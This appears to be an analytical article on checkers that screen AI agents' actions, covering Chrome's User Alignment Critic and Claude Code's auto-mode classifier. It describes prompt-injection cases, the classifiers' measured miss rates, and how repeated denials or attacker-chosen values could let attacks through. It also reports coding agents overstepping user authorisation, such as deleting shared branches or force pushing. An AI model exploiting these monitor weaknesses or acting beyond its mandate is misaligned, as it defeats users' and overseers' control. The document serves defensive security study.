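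$$a = F(s \,\|\, u \,\|\, d), \qquad c = g(u, a, p)$$

Text on a hostile page can't reach the checker directly, because $d$ is not an input to $g$. The page can still influence the action, so some information about the page may affect the verdict through the action, much as the main model's reply can carry information about the system prompt to an exchange classifier. A click carries very little information, but a computer command can be long enough to contain persuasive text. Withholding the page therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, to mislead the checker.

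This design also relies on the user's honesty, because the checker compares the agent's proposed actions with the user's request. If a bank customer asks for a £500 refund that she isn't owed, the proposed refund matches her request and can pass the check. To prevent such refunds, the bank would have to put its own limits in the checker's policy $p$ or in the payment system.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

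Google announced an action checker for the agent in its Chrome browser in December 2025. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that a planning model uses web page content to choose each step. A separate model, the User Alignment Critic, then checks whether that step serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives metadata about the proposed action but no unfiltered web content. Google based the design partly on the dual LLM pattern and CaMeL.

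Suppose a user asks the agent to put a blue T-shirt in her basket at an online shop, and a product review contains hidden instructions to open her webmail and forward her messages. If the planner proposes opening the webmail, the critic compares that step with the user's request and should veto it. The critic then gives the planner feedback, and the planner tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

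Chrome also limits which sites the agent can use. Browsers normally stop one origin (roughly, one website) from reading another's data, but an agent that works across several sites could carry data between them. To limit this, Chrome uses what Parker describes as Agent Origin Sets, which are two lists of origins for each session. The agent may read pages from read-only origins. On read-writable origins, it may also click and type. In the example, the shop would be read-writable, a site with a size guide might be read-only, and the webmail would be on neither list. Google first released a simpler version that tracks only the read-writable set.

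When the planner proposes a new origin, a gating function that never receives untrusted web content decides whether the task needs it. This function is a variant of the critic, so the two checks may make some of the same mistakes, and the site limits are probably not a fully independent safeguard.

Several other guardrails don't depend on the critic. Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a saved password. The agent also tries to pause before making a payment or sending a message. Ordinary code limits model-written web addresses to known public ones, much like the approved list that Willison recommends. Another classifier scans each page for injections while the planner runs and can stop actions based on that page.

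Google runs automated attacks on the agent and uses their success rates to guide its engineers, but Parker's announcement gives neither those rates nor any for the critic or the other guardrails. The agent reached users in January 2026 under the name auto browse, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). Berschadski's *Future Mode Part 2* (2026) described the same critic in August, again without figures. Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* calls the agent experimental and makes users responsible for its actions.

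### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic has published error rates for a similar checker in Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code originally asked for approval before it ran a command on the user's computer or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that many stopped paying close attention, much as Willison had predicted in 2023. Auto mode, introduced in 2026, gives these decisions to a classifier.

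Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for problems that involve no attacker. One is overeagerness, where an agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code, and it tried to delete branches on the shared server. An agent can also misjudge what an action will affect, for instance by mistaking a shared resource for a test copy. The classifier applies the same rules when a prompt injection causes the action.

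Many actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code lets the agent read and search files without a check, and edit files inside the project without one, since the user can review those changes later. The classifier judges most shell commands, web requests, uses of external tools and changes outside the project. Its policy has more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, sending it to outsiders or disabling security logs. The policy also defines which services are trusted, which by default includes only the code repository in use.

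Claude Code removes two kinds of text before it sends the transcript to the classifier:

- **The agent's own messages.** An agent could otherwise argue for a dangerous action, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. Claude Code also removes the agent's description of each tool call and leaves only the part that will run.
- **Tool results.** These include web pages, file contents and command output, which is where injected instructions arrive.

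The classifier therefore gets the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Suppose a file contains an instruction to post the project's stored passwords to a web address "for validation", and the agent tries to do it. The classifier never gets the file, but it can detect from the command alone that the user did not ask the agent to send passwords anywhere.

The check has two stages. In the first, the classifier answers yes or no in a single token, following an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the second stage runs the same model on the same input but asks it to reason before deciding. Only the final instruction differs, so the server can reuse nearly all the computation it did on the input in the first stage.

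Withholding tool results protects the classifier but not the main model, which needs to read them. A separate probe therefore scans each result before it reaches the main model. If the result looks like an injection, the probe adds a warning to treat the content with suspicion and return to the user's request. To cause a harmful action, an attacker has to get past the probe, take over the main model, and then get it to propose an action that the classifier accepts.

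### Subagents and project files

An agent can give part of a task to a second agent, called a subagent. The subagent receives the first agent's instructions in place of the user's message, so any task looks as though the user authorised it. The classifier therefore checks the task at the handover, when it can still compare the task with the user's real request. It also checks the subagent's actions during the work.

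An agent may give a subagent a harmless task, and the subagent may then read a hostile web page. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions and, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, its final report. If the classifier flags anything, Claude Code still delivers the report to the first agent, with a security warning at the top. The report is free text, so this check does expose the classifier to words that an attacker may have influenced. If those words mislead the classifier, the first agent gets no warning, but the classifier still has to approve that agent's next actions.

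Another exception is CLAUDE.md, a file in which developers write instructions for the agent about their project. The classifier also receives this file, so that a rule such as "never force push" (never overwrite the shared history of the code) applies to both the agent and the classifier. But someone who downloads a stranger's project may also download the stranger's CLAUDE.md. Anthropic recognises a similar risk. According to its configuration guide, the classifier ignores auto mode rules in a project's own settings files because a project could otherwise supply its own permissions.

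According to the current documentation, tool results are removed from the requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. In many sessions, however, Anthropic's server now reviews the actions as part of requests to the main model.

### Measured error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions: 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' work, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out (exfiltration). The false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that the classifier allowed.

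| Stages used | False positives, real tool calls | False negatives, overeager actions | False negatives, exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage clears about 95% of the harmless actions that the first one flags. It also lets through about 11% of the flagged overeager actions and 4% of the flagged exfiltration attempts. Anthropic accepts the extra misses because a classifier that blocked one harmless action in twelve would interrupt users constantly.

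If errors are independent, a 0.4% rate of wrongful blocks gives a session with 200 checked actions a 55% chance of at least one. The session continues after a block, and Claude Code tells the agent to look for a safer way to do the job. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds one.

The 17% figure is the least certain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes any dangerous action that nobody noticed. The exfiltration rate is based on many more cases, but these were synthetic, and real attempts could be easier or harder to detect.

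These are also a company's tests of its own product. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) criticizes such tests for covering one agent on a closed set of cases. The paper's benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs across four agent products, but it measures how agents behave and does not test a checker like this one.

Anthropic also varied what the transcript contained. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and makes the agent's own account less likely to affect the verdict. That would fit She and colleagues' finding that irrelevant passages made guardrails less reliable. When the classifier received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, so Anthropic kept the user's messages.

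This comparison suggests that withholding content can improve the verdicts as well as protect them. But Anthropic gives no figures for it and does not report separate results for the agent's messages and the tool results, so either could have caused most of the harm. The comparison also used overeager actions, so the claim that withholding tool results protects the classifier from injected text rests on the design rather than on this test.

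### Attacker-chosen values

Suppose a user asks her agent to pay the plumber's invoice, which is in her email. An attacker has sent a fake copy with a different account number, and the agent proposes paying £180 to that account. The payment is for the amount on the invoice, as she requested. A checker that has not seen the emails can't tell that the account number is wrong, so it would probably allow the payment.

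*APEX* (2026) makes the same point about systems that derive their rules from the user's task. A value chosen by an attacker can satisfy every rule if it comes from an authorised source and is a permitted argument to a permitted action. For example, a user might authorise an agent to read her email and make a payment, and the attacker chooses only the account, through an email the agent reads.

*PlanGuard* (2026) describes a checker that compares values as well as actions. An isolated planner receives the user's instruction and a list of the available tools, then lists the expected actions. If the agent's proposed action exactly matches one of these, the software approves it at once. The planner cannot predict an account number that the user never gave, so a payment to that account would go to a second check, in which a language model decides whether the difference is harmless.

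That second model also receives the reasoning the agent wrote before proposing the action. If the false invoice misled the agent, its reasoning will probably describe the account as the plumber's. Anthropic removes the agent's messages to try to avoid this problem.

For payments, it is better to check the value against something the attacker doesn't control. Ordinary code could allow payments only to accounts the user has paid before and ask her about any new one. Chrome also pauses before a payment, which gives her a chance to notice a wrong account if she knows the right one.

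Some attacks cause harm without the agent taking any action. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that blocks unauthorised tool calls, but the paper excludes from its scope attacks that only change what the agent tells the user. For example, an injection could make the agent summarise an email wrongly or put a misleading link in its answer. The paper also excludes ambiguous requests, such as "pay the bill" when there are several invoices.

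### Lost provenance

Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code can't check provenance, or where a piece of information came from. If a user asks Claude Code to cancel a job on a shared computer and the agent proposes to cancel job abc123, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that ID in a list or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better protection against injection. The classifier handles some of these cases by blocking actions whose target the agent has guessed.

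Without tool results, the classifier also can't always determine what a command does. It can judge a program that the agent writes and then runs, because writing it was a tool call. But if the agent deletes a folder whose name is stored in a variable, and the value came from a tool result, the classifier can't identify the folder. Claude Code's default rules block such a deletion until the user names the folder or the agent writes its full path in the command.

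Developers can give the classifier some of the missing context without showing it free text from outsiders. When a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and tells the classifier. It also checks whether the destination of a code upload is public, private or trusted. These answers come from ordinary software and have only a few possible values, much like typed output.

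This kind of context seems to help. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about the project, including whether its code was public and whether it had unsaved changes. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%. On test attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed. It also missed about 2% of the attacks that the old version had caught.

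Other systems try to preserve provenance instead of replacing it. ARGUS, which *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) describes briefly, builds a graph of what influenced each proposed action and requires the action to have trusted support. MELON runs the agent a second time on the same web pages and files but with a neutral task. If the agent proposes the same action again, the content probably caused it, because the user's task was missing. But MELON has to run a model on the hostile text twice. *APEX* also points out that knowing what caused an action doesn't show whether the user authorised it.

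### Mistaken consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to clean up a pull request, a set of proposed code changes. The agent proposes a force push, which overwrites the shared history, and the classifier treats the clean-up request as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the policy but found no change that did more good than harm.

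A better model might not solve this completely, because people often leave the limits of a request unstated. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) judges agents by the user's "effective mandate", the actions a reasonable user would think they had authorised. That standard seems sensible, but reasonable users may disagree about whether a clean-up includes deleting something.

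Claude Code's current rules address some of this uncertainty by requiring more explicit consent. A user who wants a force push has to name the action and the branch it will affect, and the approval normally covers only that action. Some rules, including the default one against data exfiltration, have no exception for consent, so a user who wants to do something they forbid has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

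The classifier also has to apply limits that the user sets during the conversation. If a user tells the agent not to publish anything until she has reviewed it, the classifier rereads that message each time it checks an action. In a long session, Claude Code may shorten the conversation to save space and lose the message, so Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for any limit that must always hold.

### Denials that return to the agent

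When the classifier blocks an action, the main model receives the reason. This helps an uncompromised agent find a safer method, but if an injection has already taken over the agent, it helps the attacker find an action the classifier will allow. Chrome's critic also returns feedback to its planner, so it carries the same risk.

In most sessions, Claude Code now gives the agent only the name of the rule that the classifier applied, such as "Data Exfiltration", rather than a written explanation. Like other typed output, the label can't carry an attacker's instructions, but a compromised agent can still learn from it which rule to avoid.

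Claude Code also limits the number of attempts by going back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. If the classifier missed each exfiltration attempt independently 5.7% of the time, an attacker would have a 16% chance of success in three attempts and a 69% chance in twenty. The independence assumption is crude, because repeating the same action will usually get the same verdict, which makes these figures too high. However, an agent that learns from each denial could succeed more often.

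The limits are weaker in unattended runs, when there is no one to ask. Anthropic originally had Claude Code end such a run when it reached either limit. The current version refuses the blocked action but lets the run continue, so a compromised agent can keep trying. An operator who leaves an agent running overnight should probably have the run stop after repeated denials.

### The default since August 2026

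On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. It has since made auto mode the usual default for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor on every plan. Anthropic argued that auto mode's classifier is at least as safe as typical users, who by then approved 97% of permission requests.

Its main evidence was an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

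The gap is too large to dismiss, but the testers were not working on their own projects, and a developer whose own data is at risk may be more careful. Auto mode also missed 11% of clearly dangerous commands, so someone who reads every request carefully could be safer without it.

Auto mode also did better in a separate comparison of real sessions. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of this gap.

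Anthropic commissioned a company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against prompt injection. The company ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each on three Claude models, and none of the 720 attempts on each model succeeded in auto mode. However, when Claude Code ran without permission checks, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average, or about two of 2,160 across the three models, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and attacks designed for the newer models might have succeeded more often.

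The same test gives better evidence for automatic review in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time in Codex with full access, but 5.83% with automatic review. The reviewer therefore seems to have stopped about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these results, so the current figure may differ.

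Later in August, according to Willison (2026), the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that a hostile environment could still lead Claude Code to run harmful code in auto mode. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, notes that Rehberger ran each version of the attack only five times. Crosley also reports Anthropic's reply that auto mode is a best-effort convenience feature and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation combined with limits on network access. According to Anthropic's own account of auto mode, many developers avoid that kind of isolation because they have to configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks it.
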